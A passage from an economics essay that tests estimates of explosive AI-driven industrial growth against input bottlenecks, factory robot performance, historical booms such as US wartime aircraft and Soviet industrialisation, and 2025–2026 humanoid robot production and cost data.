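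Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in this model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas firms would direct their research at whatever was holding them back. He adds that AI that can work like an employee would increase the supply of labour itself. Both points seem right for tasks that are hard to automate, but neither helps if the law or the customer requires a person to do the work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

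### Can the fast industries leave the slow ones behind?

Output in the weak-links model is all of GDP, so a kindergarten class that needs a human teacher counts as a weak link. *the economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a January 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the wrong way to think about automated industry. Growing one sector tenfold does not require ten times as many lawsuits or doctors' appointments. A core of automated mines and factories could keep growing as long as it needed nothing from the sectors that stayed slow. For the same reason, restaurants don't limit growth in von Neumann's model.

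One reader raised the common objection that such a core would have to contain most of the economy, because almost every industry is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire. The essay's author, who has worked as a manufacturing engineer, thinks the core would be much smaller than today's manufacturing.

The reader's objection is a good reason to doubt that a small core could separate early. It is less of a problem for a large core, because a loop that makes its own steel doesn't depend on outsiders for it. But even a large core is vulnerable if a chain of purchases ends in work only a person can do. In a densely connected economy, every product could depend on one such task, which could then slow production of everything.

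Researchers could add a row to the input–output table for the hours of work that robots can't do in each industry, then trace those hours through all the suppliers. If machinery, metals and construction needed almost none, or if the hours per unit fell as fast as output grew, the core could grow by itself. If the hours per unit stayed constant, the workforce would eventually limit its growth. Researchers could also study highly automated factories. If the remaining human tasks are weak links, their share of costs should rise as the machines around them get cheaper.

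At present, both sides mostly assume an answer to whether machines can do everything the loop needs. Binder assumes they can, while *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks and works out the consequences.

### Parts that few firms can make

In the LessWrong essay, the core can buy chips and rare earths from outside at first. These are among the hardest things for a machine economy to make itself, along with chip-printing machines and the precision parts in robot joints.

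| Part | Who makes it | Time to add capacity | Simpler substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced processors | TSMC, Samsung and Intel | About 3.5 years for TSMC's first Arizona plant | Older chips, which use more power per calculation |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns | Only ASML, in the Netherlands | Probably years, because key parts such as the mirrors also have a single supplier | Deep-ultraviolet machines from ASML, Nikon and Canon |
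| Precision bearings | About half a dozen large groups in Europe, Japan and the US, and many Chinese firms | 1–2 years, like most factories | Lower-grade or plain bearings |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push | Far fewer firms than make bearings | 1–2 years, or longer if grinding machines are scarce | Ball screws or geared motors |
| Rare-earth magnets | China makes about nine-tenths | About three years for a recent plant in Texas | Ferrite magnets or motors without magnets, both heavier |

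Replacing bearings, screws and magnets looks manageable. The substitutes make a robot heavier or less precise, but robots are such a small part of the machine economy that somewhat worse ones would hardly change its growth rate.

Chips are harder to supply. If a chip plant takes 3.5 years to build, an economy growing at 0.59 per year will be almost eight times as large when the plant opens as when construction began. Materials would wait an average of about 1.75 years before producing anything, which would nearly triple their cost. Doubling the electronics industry's capital needs lowered the growth rate by around 6%, so nearly tripling them might lower it by about 10%. Planning is the bigger problem, because investors would have to order chip plants years before the economy was large enough to need them.

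If lithography machines ran short, the loop could use older chips. These would make computing more expensive, but a tenfold rise in the cost of both robots and computing reduces Binder's estimated growth rate by only about 40%. Relying on a single firm like ASML is mainly a risk during the first few doublings. A mature loop could build more factories to make lithography machines, provided its AI had learned what ASML's engineers and suppliers know.

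### What factory robots can do

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots on specific tasks for the research institute Epoch AI. Robots that pick and place varied items already work in commercial warehouses, and roboticists put their reliability above 99%. But no robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC case. In the best attempt at assembling IKEA furniture, a robot positioned the planks while a person drove in the screws. Robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as people, though they could make up for some of this by working 20 hours a day. Rivière and Denain see a bigger obstacle: few robots have shown that they can handle new objects or tasks without extensive retraining.

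Factory results from 2026 are similar. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, humanoids from the company Figure move components from containers into trolleys. AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor* quotes a BMW vice-president as saying they are "still slower than humans". Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a robot from the Chinese company Aitu separates pieces of fabric with a 97% success rate, but Aitu's general manager says such robots can't yet run an entire production flow without people. A Chinese news report, 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026), puts the robot's efficiency at 20–30% of a worker's. Aitu estimates a payback time of 18 months, about 13 times the six weeks in Binder's example.

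Robots do best on short, repetitive jobs. Xinhua describes one called the G2 that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, where a worker takes about 18.

Success rates also show how much human help a robot needs. The table assumes that a person takes two minutes to deal with each failure.

| Task | Success rate | Robot's time per cycle | Human help per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
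| Fitting self-tapping nuts at a Xiaomi car factory | 90.2% over three hours | 76 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Loading parts at a maker of wheel bearings | Over 98% | 35–40 seconds | Up to 2.4 seconds |
| Placing tablets in a test station | Over 99.9% | 19–20 seconds | Up to 0.12 seconds |

The figures for nuts come from New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, those for bearing parts from City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* and those for tablets from IIoT World. A skilled worker loads a bearing part in about 15 seconds, so 2.4 seconds of help is 16% of the original work. If all the freed workers became helpers, output could grow only about sixfold before labour ran short. Tablet output could grow more than 160-fold if a worker would need 20 seconds for each tablet. Going from 98% to 99.9% therefore makes a large difference. These figures mostly come from the companies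 involved and leave out the work of setting up and repairing the robots. The bearing robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily.

Hours worked matter just as much. About a dozen robots at the bearing factory handled 60,000 parts in a year, in around 1,000 hours of running time. At 35–40 seconds each, 60,000 parts take 580–670 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for the whole group, or roughly 80 hours per robot. A skilled worker could have loaded the same parts in 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. Binder's robots work almost all of the 8,760 hours in a year. The robot maker AGIBOT has proposed a measure that would make such comparisons routine, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. It multiplies the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and their efficiency at the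 task.

Most of this evidence concerns moving things in orderly buildings. City News Service reports that humanoids are at least eight years away from assembling wiring harnesses, welding or painting in car production, though fixed robot arms have long welded and painted cars. Construction, the largest sector in Binder's machine economy, is further behind. Rivière and Denain found mostly specialised robots that do single steps, such as bricklaying or surveying, on sites that change constantly. Robots have yet to do much of the loop's work outside a trial, though this does not refute a calculation that assumes much better AI.

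### Permits, grid connections and export licences

A machine economy also needs permission, which machines can't supply. Officials have to approve mines and factories, a grid operator has to agree to connect them, and the number of applications could double as often as the economy does. Larger projects and standard designs would reduce the work per factory, and AI could prepare the paperwork, but a government may still want a person to make the decision. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human verification is the ultimate bottleneck and would hold back growth even if AI did 99% of the work. If the remaining 1% took a hundredth of today's working hours and everyone could do it, output could still grow a hundredfold. If only today's inspectors could do it, output couldn't grow until they became more productive.

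Export controls can suddenly cut off an input. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5, days after its release. Binder attributes the restriction to the hacking abilities of current models. A foreign factory whose robots depended on such a model could have lost its control software even though all its machines still worked.

Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He thinks that if one country banned robot factories, another would accept them and grow rich, and that stopping every country would be very hard. His argument is convincing for factory sites, which many countries can offer, but much less so for inputs that only one or two countries supply. A government that welcomed robot factories would still need Dutch permission to import ASML's most advanced machines and, unless it used substitutes,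 Chinese permission to import many rare-earth magnets. During the first few doublings, a handful of governments could slow growth in many other countries. Their influence would fade as other countries learned to make these parts or do without them.

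## Checking the estimate against the fastest industrial growth on record

Past industrial booms let us check the estimate without relying on input–output tables. US aircraft makers doubled their output about every 1.4 years between 1937 and 1944, close to the 1.2 years Binder estimates for a whole machine economy. Soviet industry, a famous case of rapid growth, took about six years to double in the 1930s. The two cases differ so much because a single industry can grow in ways that a whole economy can't.

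### Finding a fair comparison

Suppose an economy has $100 billion of capital and adds $5 billion a year. An industry with $1 billion of capital can double in a year if it gets a fifth of the new investment, even though the economy grows by only 5%. Aircraft makers were in this position. They bought machine tools, aluminum and buildings from the rest of the economy, and their aircraft didn't help to build more aircraft factories. Their growth shows how fast people can build and organise plants when other industries supply the inputs, but not how fast all those industries could grow together.

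Converting existing plants can be faster still. Before the war, the value of US aircraft production was only 3.5% of the value of car production. If a tenth of the car industry's capacity had switched to aircraft and been equally productive, it would have added almost three times the aircraft industry's output without any new factories.

Growth rates during recovery from a collapse are also misleading. Soviet industrial output fell by 80% between 1913 and 1920, then grew by about 23% a year until 1928, faster than under the Five-Year Plans that followed. Much of this growth came from restarting idle plants. The Soviet planner Vladimir Bazarov warned that development would slow once those plants were back in use, according to the collection *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*.

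The best comparison for a machine economy is therefore a whole country's industry during a period when it was mostly building new plants. The Soviet Union from 1928 to 1937 fits well, and it also grew unusually fast. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen 2001) finds that between 1928 and 1970 it outperformed every country that started with a similar income except Japan.

Official Soviet statistics exaggerate industrial growth. Smirnov (2015), in *Growth and Crises in the Planned and Market Russian Economies*, explains that Soviet statisticians compared prices only for unchanged products. If a factory modified a machine slightly, it could charge a higher price, and the statistics recorded no inflation. Official figures show industrial output in Russia rising fivefold between 1961 and 1990, while independent estimates based on physical quantities show only a 2.5-fold rise. Nutter,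 Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *Growth of Industrial Production in the Soviet Union*, built an index from output figures for individual industries, which they considered more reliable than the official total. Their index may still overstate growth because it doesn't account for declining quality.

The table uses their index for the revised Soviet figures and Smirnov for the official ones.

| Case | Period | Size at the start | Growth per year | Doubling time |
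|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industry | 1875–1887 | About the same as Soviet industry in 1928 | 6.7% | 11 years |
| US industry in wartime | 1940–1945 | About 14 times Soviet industry in 1928 | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Soviet industry, revised | 1928–1937 | 9% of US industry | 12.1% | 6.1 years |
| Soviet industry, revised, fastest years | 1933–1937 | 1.5 times its 1928 output | 17% | 4.5 years |
| Russian industry, official | 1929–1937, except 1933 | Largest Soviet republic | 10% to 20% or more | About 4 to 7 years |
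| Soviet industry, recovery | 1920–1928 | A fifth of its 1913 output | 23% | 3.4 years |
| US aircraft | 1937–1944 | 3,100 aircraft a year | 64% | 1.4 years |

The two wartime rows show how much the choice of comparison matters. Aircraft output rose more than thirtyfold in seven years, but US industry as a whole produced only about 60% more in 1945 than in 1940. (The last months of 1945 were already peacetime, so growth up to the wartime peak was faster.)

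### How US aircraft production grew

The US aircraft industry was tiny before World War II. Most of the 3,100 aircraft it made in 1937 were small private planes, and its output was worth about a quarter as much as the country's can production. In May 1940, days after Germany invaded France, President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 planes. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) recounts that the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets thought the country lacked the capacity to make that many. In 1944 alone, the industry made about 100,000.

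Funding did not limit production. Aircraft purchases peaked at 10% of prewar GDP, and most contracts covered the manufacturer's costs plus a fixed fee per plane. During the war, the military also bought standard models and had separate centres modify them, so factories could make the same plane repeatedly. Before the war, manufacturers had built most aircraft to each buyer's detailed specifications.

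Ilzetzki uses monthly reports from the manufacturers to measure the inputs to this growth from January 1942. Hours worked and factory floor space both rose by a factor of about 2.5, while the number of aircraft produced rose by a factor of 3.5. The industry therefore made about 1.4 times as many planes with the same hours and floor space. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in hours and floor space accounts for a little over 70% of the growth, and higher productivity accounts for the rest.

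The 2.5-fold increase in floor space includes both new and converted factories, so it doesn't show how much came from each. But the increase closely followed spending on structures and equipment, with a lag of about nine months, which suggests that new construction was important. That lag is somewhat longer than the six-month average for structures in Binder's standard case, even though these factories had a wartime government's support.

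Longer shifts helped raise output mainly in the first year. Before the war, a typical plant ran the equivalent of 60 full hours a week, or about 35% of the time. By the end of 1942, the median plant ran the equivalent of 87 hours, or 52%, which could have raised output by almost half without any new floor space. Utilization then fell quickly while production kept rising. Even at its peak, the median plant was far from the round-the-clock operation that Binder calls emergency utilization. Its later shifts had fewer workers than the first, a problem that a robot workforce might not have.

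**Learning and better methods.** Manufacturers replaced almost handmade production with production lines and interchangeable parts, gave more work to subcontractors, and tried to reduce absenteeism. Part of the measured gain may have come from better equipment instead, because floor space doesn't measure how many machines a factory holds.

Plants with more experience were more productive, but the government also gave more orders to plants that were already productive, so it is hard to tell how much of the learning came from making more planes. Ilzetzki addresses this by using changes in military strategy. When the air force needed more bombers, for example, orders rose at bomber plants for reasons that had little to do with how well any one plant was run. Across 204 combinations of plant and aircraft model, he finds that 1% more demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent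 within a year. If the same relationship holds for large changes, doubling a plant's orders would make it about 26% more productive. The gains were largest in plants that were already near capacity, which is good evidence that shortages can cause improvements as well as delays.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that better-run organisations might triple physical output. The wartime gain in productivity was well short of that, at 1.4-fold, if all aircraft count equally. But bombers are much heavier and more complex than trainers, and measured by weight, productivity rose roughly 3.5-fold. The true gain was probably somewhere in between, because a plane twice as heavy takes less than twice as much work. Aircraft plants also had more room to improve than most of today's factories, because they were only starting to adopt mass production.

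German aircraft production grew similarly under a different type of contract. Scherner and Streb (2017) used the audit reports of six firms to test the usual story that the armaments minister Albert Speer caused a sudden "miracle" after 1941. They found continuous growth from learning and added capital. Germany had replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices in 1937 and decided in 1938 to concentrate on a few types of aircraft. Since US output surged under cost-plus contracts, the type of contract probably mattered less than standard designs, new capacity and a buyer who wanted every plane.

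### Why whole economies grew more slowly

An ordinary economy uses most of its new machines in textile mills, bakeries and other producers of consumer goods, not to make more machines. The Soviet economist Grigory Fel'dman based a growth model on this fact in 1928, and the Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis independently developed the same model in 1953. It became the basis of India's Second Five-Year Plan. In *National Income and Its Growth*, Fel'dman argued that faster growth depends on the sector that makes production equipment, because workers in every other sector need that equipment.

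In the Fel'dman–Mahalanobis model, one sector makes machines and the other makes consumer goods. Let *m* be the share of machine output that goes back into making machines, and *v* the cost of a machine-making plant, measured in years of its own output. If the machine sector makes *Y* worth of machines a year, it invests *mY* in itself. That pays for new plants with a yearly output of *mY*/*v*, so the sector grows at the rate

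*g* = *m*/*v*,

before wear. In the long run, the consumer sector grows at the same rate, because all its new equipment comes from the machine sector.

| Share reinvested in machine-making, *m* | *g* if *v* is 2 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.035 | 20 years |
| 23% | 0.115 | 6.0 years |
| 30% | 0.15 | 4.6 years |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.4 years |

The same plants can therefore produce slow or very fast growth, depending on where their output goes. The last row is the model's version of von Neumann's maximum growth rate, with no output going to consumer industries.

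The first two rows use Soviet data. Allen estimates that *m* rose from 7% in the 1920s to 23% in the mid-1930s. The resulting growth rate of 0.115 is close to the 12.1% a year that Nutter and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since *m* reached 23% only halfway through the period and 2 years is an illustrative value for *v*.

The growth of individual sectors also fits the model. These figures for 1928–1937 come from *Aggregative Growth Trends*, a chapter of Nutter and colleagues' book:

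| Soviet sector | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | 42.3% | 2.0 years |
| All civilian machinery | 31.0% | 2.6 years |
| Fuel and electricity | 18.0% | 4.2 years |
| Iron and steel | 17.1% | 4.4 years |
| Construction materials | 9.1% | 8.0 years |
| Consumer goods | 5.5% | 13 years |

Machinery grew more than twice as fast as industry overall, as expected when planners send machines back to machine-makers. It also grew faster than the model predicts with *m* at 23%, unless a plant cost less than the value of a year's output. But Allen's *m* also covers construction, and the construction materials sector grew much more slowly.

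Allen tested the model by simulating the Soviet economy under different policies and comparing the capital stock outside agriculture in 1939. With profit-seeking firms, raising *m* from 7% to 23% increased that stock by 59%, from 163 to 259 billion rubles. (Allen writes 90%, but his table doesn't support that.) Giving firms output targets and enough credit to meet them added another 23%, because they hired people whom profit-seeking firms would have left unemployed. Forcing peasants into collective farms, which caused enormous suffering and contributed to famine, added only 8%.

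The model also predicts how long consumers must wait to benefit from a higher *m*. If two economies start with the same plants and *v* is 2 years, but *m* is 7% in one and 23% in the other, the second builds fewer consumer-goods plants at first. Its machine sector grows so much faster, however, that it has more of them after about four and a half years. The wait is proportional to *v*, so it would be almost seven years if *v* were 3. In Allen's simulations, a higher *m* had also raised consumption per head by 1940.

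*Simple Equations of the Fel’dman Model* (2019) sets out the model's two strong assumptions. The first is that capital can't move between sectors, which rules out the conversions that help in wartime. The second, more important assumption is that any number of workers is available. This was roughly true of the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Nutter and colleagues think agriculture could have released many workers at the time with little loss of output. Hours worked in industry doubled between 1928 and 1937, which accounts for about 70% of the growth in output on a logarithmic scale.

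By the 1970s, the Soviet Union had run out of spare workers. Allen reports that capital still grew by 7.9% a year in 1970–1975, but total output grew by only 3.7%. He mostly blames terrible investment decisions after the labour surplus ended, while other economists blame poor technology or diminishing returns to capital. If diminishing returns were to blame, the Soviet Union had the same problem as the machine shop, with too many machines for its workers.

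### Does history set an upper limit?

Someone could reasonably treat the best historical growth rates as an upper limit. Governments have often wanted faster growth and had the power to demand it, but they still had to find competent managers, coordinate suppliers and finish construction projects. Soviet planners could direct a whole country's investment, yet Soviet industry took more than four years to double even in its fastest stretch. Official industrial growth fell to 5% in 1933, a year of famine and declining railway freight, and Smirnov thinks total output probably shrank. If organisational problems like these set the limit, a machine economy could have all the robots it needed and still be unable to use them productively.

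The Soviet Union was also catching up. Nutter and colleagues found that the industries furthest behind their US counterparts tended to grow fastest, and most industries slowed as they got larger. A machine economy at the technological frontier couldn't copy a more advanced country. This is a weaker objection to Binder's estimate, because he assumes that the economy keeps using known production methods, so each new steel mill would be a copy of one that already works.

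Binder thinks the historical record sets no such limit, because past economies always needed workers and consumed most of what they made. He compares sceptics to Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off and said he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Experience with ordinary explosives was irrelevant to a nuclear chain reaction. The comparison is a fair warning against extrapolating from cases with a different mechanism. But physicists had produced a controlled chain reaction before they tested the bomb, whereas nobody has yet run a closed loop of machines at any scale.

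A rough calculation supports Binder's explanation. Soviet investment rose from 8% of output in 1928 to over 20% in the mid-1930s, and capital grew by 9% a year between 1928 and 1940. If investing a fifth of output makes capital grow by 9% a year, investing all of it would make capital grow by about 45% a year and double in about a year and a half. This is close to Binder's estimate, even though the data come from another country and reflect 1930s technology. The 45% figure is probably too low in one respect, since the average investment rate was below 20% and some of the investment only replaced worn-out capital. However, the calculation assumes that labour is unlimited and that an economy can manage five times as much construction equally well. Someone who thinks organisation sets the limit would reject the second assumption.

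The aircraft industry gives some evidence about that assumption. It grew by 64% a year while finding workers in an economy close to full employment, building factories and changing its production methods. Organisational problems didn't prevent very fast growth, even in an industry that became the country's largest. But it could take the best managers and scarce materials from other industries, and all industries can't do that at once. AI could relieve the shortage of managers, because copying a good AI manager would cost little. It would help less with permits or bad plans, and a bad plan could spread faster if every factory relied on the same AI.

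The two views make similar predictions at first. Binder expects electricity output to double about four years after AI becomes able to do people's work. During that time, most of the automated factories will still have to be built. Soviet fuel and electricity output doubled in 4.2 years, though from a much smaller base. The slower market transition estimated earlier, with a first doubling in 5.3 to 6.7 years, is close to the record for Soviet industry as a whole. These precedents therefore give little reason to reject either estimate of the first doubling.

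The fastest Soviet growth and Binder's path differ on the second doubling. If the Soviet rate is the limit, output would be about 2.5 times its starting level after six years. On Binder's path it would be four times, because the second doubling takes only two years, and later doublings would be faster still. No country in the table has sustained such growth across its industry. Past booms are therefore a good reason to be less confident in yearly doubling. They are only weak grounds for ruling it out, because none of those countries could manufacture workers.

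Construction times would be an earlier sign of which view is right. If organisation is the limit, projects should take longer and more plants should stand unfinished as a country invests a larger share of its output. If labour and consumption are the limits, automated builders should be able to finish many more factories at once, with each taking little longer to build. The nine-month lag between spending and usable floor space in wartime aircraft plants would be a useful benchmark.

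## Checking the estimate against real robot production

We can use the growth of robot production to judge whether enough robots would be available when AI becomes able to control them. Robots make up only 1.4% of output in Binder's machine economy, but without robots the other sectors would still need people. Robot makers, like wartime aircraft makers, buy their inputs from other industries, so we can't infer from their growth how fast a whole machine economy would double.

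### Industrial robots

Most factory robots are programmable arms that weld, paint or move parts. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number in use at 5 million, up 9%. At that rate the stock doubles every eight years. The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, so it doesn't foresee a sudden acceleration.

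Many new robots only replace old ones. The stock of robots in 2024 was 4,664,000, according to I-Connect007's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years*, and a 9% increase adds about 420,000. About 180,000 of the robots installed in 2025 must therefore have replaced retired ones.

This slow growth probably reflects demand rather than a limit on production. Installations rose by 20% in China in 2025 but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany, so manufacturers could presumably have made more. Price isn't an obvious obstacle either. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values a year's installations at $16.7 billion. Dividing that by the 542,000 robots in IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) gives about $31,000 each, close to what Binder supposes for a humanoid. However, setting up an arm for a particular job costs extra, and the arm can then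 do little else.

### Humanoid shipments in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid robot shipments are far smaller but growing much faster. The research firm Counterpoint counts more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, compared with roughly 16,000 in 2025, which would mean shipments are doubling about every seven months.

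Analysts disagree about what to count. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, while Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100. The Chinese company AgiBot sells many robots with a human-like torso on wheels, and its rival Unitree objects to calling them humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). If those robots were excluded, Unitree might still be the largest maker.

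Unitree is the best-documented maker because it had to file three years of accounts before its shares could trade in Shanghai. It sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). It sold 5 of these in 2023 and 410 in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, which leaves 5,217 for 2025. The company reports shipping more than 5,500 that year. This figure is presumably higher because the company had not yet booked some shipments as sales.

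The figures for AgiBot are company claims and analysts' estimates. The company announced in September 2026 that it had built 20,000 robots in total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That total roughly matches Counterpoint's estimates, but the two may not be independent, since analysts often rely on what companies tell them.

In the table, the 2026 figures for the three Chinese makers combine Counterpoint's first-half numbers with the makers' shares of the third quarter. Most of the targets come from an unofficial tally by the website Live in the Future. Tesla's targets come from IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. The figure for Tesla's 2025 output comes from Robozaps' *Humanoid robot market size*, a weak source published on a vendor's blog.

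| Maker | 2025 | 2026 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree (China) | 5,217 sold (filed) | About 11,200 by September | About 10,000 a year from 2026 | Met |
| AgiBot (China) | No filed figure | About 14,300 by September | About 20,000 in 2026 | Nearly met at the third-quarter pace |
| UBTech (China) | No humanoid total | About 4,100 by September | 5,000 of its Walker S factory robots in 2026; 10,000 humanoids in 2027 | Open |
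| Tesla (US) | About 800 (unofficial) | Fewer than 600 by June | 5,000 in 2025; at least 50,000 in 2026 | First missed, second almost certainly missed |
| Figure (US) | No filed figure | Fewer than 600 by June | 12,000 a year in 2026–2027; "a path to" 100,000 by 2029 | Open |
| 1X (US) | No filed figure | Fewer than 600 by June | About 50,000 in 2027 | Open |

Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 97% of first-half shipments to Chinese companies, which leaves fewer than 600 robots for all other makers combined. Robots that Tesla builds for its own factories might not count as shipments, but it would have to build tens of thousands of them to meet its target. Orders are also easier to announce than deliveries. AgentScout's *Humanoid Robots Hit Production Scale* (2026), another weak source, reports that 1X received 10,000 pre-orders in five days for its household robot Neo.

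### Who buys them

In Counterpoint's breakdown of the first half of 2026, 33.6% of humanoids went to entertainment, 27% to research and data collection, and 19% to guiding visitors in public places. Only 12.8% went to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. That means factories received about 2,800 humanoids in six months, while they were installing roughly 300,000 ordinary industrial robots. Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70% of shipments to "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category could include robots that greet customers in shops.

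Growth followed a similar pattern in the third quarter, with most of it coming from theme parks, shops and reception desks. Counterpoint still describes factory and warehouse use as proof of concept. Universities and government-backed projects account for most demand, according to The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026). These buyers can support rapid growth from a small base, but they won't need millions of robots.

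Unitree's accounts already show some strain. Its revenue was 56% higher in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, but profit before one-off items fell by 19%, according to Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026). The company also warns in its prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), that fading demand for rented robots could lead to price cuts.

### The experience curve

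Robots should get cheaper as companies make more of them. The experience curve, also called Wright's law, describes this as a fixed percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number ever made. If the cost is *c*₀ when cumulative production is *X*₀, the cost at *X* is

*c* = *c*₀ (*X*/*X*₀)^(−*b*), with *b* = −log₂(1 − *L*).

*L* is the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling. At a learning rate of 20%, *b* is 0.32 and each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8.

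Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. For the cost to fall to $20,000, cumulative production has to double about 7.2 times (0.8^7.2 is about 0.2), which makes it about 148 times as large. An industry that has made 20,000 robots so far would have to reach a total of about 3 million, and one that has made 200,000 would have to reach about 30 million.

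| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Total from a base of 20,000 | Total from a base of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.3 | 790 million | 7.9 billion |
| 15% | 9.9 | 19 million | 190 million |
| 20% | 7.2 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 30% | 4.5 | 460,000 | 4.6 million |

Small differences in the learning rate therefore matter a great deal. It is also unclear how much past production to count as the base. The world had made around 20,000 humanoids by the end of 2025 and will have made around 75,000 by the end of 2026. But humanoid joints use motors, bearings and gears that suppliers have made for other machines for decades. If the relevant experience includes the 5 million industrial robots now in use, the same fall in cost would take 740 million robots. A sensible calculation would treat the parts separately, with a large base for motors and a small one for new kinds of hand.

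The large base of past production also explains why experience lowers the cost of mature products slowly. If the cumulative number of industrial robots doubles about every eight years, a 20% learning rate lowers their cost by less than 3% a year.

### What the measured prices show

The 20% figure comes from solar power. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a set of rough estimates from January 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd reports a range of 5–40% for other industries and takes 20% as a reasonable middle value. Ilzetzki's study of wartime aircraft plants implies a similar number. Productivity rose 26% when orders doubled, so each plane needed about 21% less labour and floor space. But he measured the response to current demand rather than to cumulative production.

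Robot prices have fallen quickly in recent years. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that costs fell by 40% in a year, after the bank had forecast a fall of 15–20%. If cumulative production doubled twice in that year, as the recent growth in humanoid production suggests, the learning rate was about 23%.

Unitree's accounts allow a better test, because they give costs as well as prices. Zhang (2026), in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*, gives the company's revenue from humanoids in each year. Zheng (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, gives the gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs. Combined with the number sold, they imply the following:

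| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Gross margin | Production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,000 yuan | 87.7% | 73,000 yuan |
| 2024 | 410 | 261,000 yuan | 69.3% | 80,000 yuan |
| 2025 | 5,217 | 166,000 yuan | 63.2% | 61,000 yuan |

Unitree's average price fell by 72% in two years, but its production cost fell by only 16%. Unitree made most of the price cut by reducing its margin, which a company can do only once. Between 2024 and 2025, cumulative sales doubled 3.8 times and the production cost fell by 24%, a learning rate of about 7% per doubling.

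Even this figure reflects both experience and a change of product. The robots sold in 2023 were full-size H1s, while most later sales were of the smaller G1, which started at 85,000 yuan when it launched in May 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. A smaller robot costs less to build even without any learning. Better motors or sensors could raise costs and hide some of the learning.

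Unitree's robot dogs have a longer record. Their average price fell from 38,600 yuan in 2022 to about 27,500 in the first nine months of 2025. Their gross margin rose from 43.7% in 2023 to 56.7% in 2025, so costs fell faster than prices. If the margin in 2022 was about the same as in 2023, the cost of a robot dog fell by around 45% while cumulative sales rose about 15-fold. The learning rate would then be roughly 15%, or more if Unitree had sold many dogs before 2022. These estimates are crude, but 15% seems a safer assumption than 20% for a robot whose design has settled.

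Subsidies make prices harder to interpret. A state-backed order can pay for robots that no factory would buy at full cost. Building them adds real production experience, but the number sold is then only weak evidence that the robots are worth their price.

For a machine economy, the useful measure is cost per unit of work. Unitree's average humanoid sold for about $24,000 in 2025, less than Binder's $30,000. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026), so its robots averaged at most about $30,000. But if a $24,000 robot works at a quarter of a person's speed, it costs as much per unit of work as a $96,000 robot working at a person's speed. Price is therefore no longer the main obstacle, unless a robot able to do factory work needs much more expensive hardware.

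### A component-by-component forecast

The researchers at Epoch AI who graded robots' skills have also estimated how fast production could grow if those skills improved suddenly. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start from current trends:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend | Doubling time after a demand shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Not given |
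| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 5–8 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 10–16 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 10–16 months |
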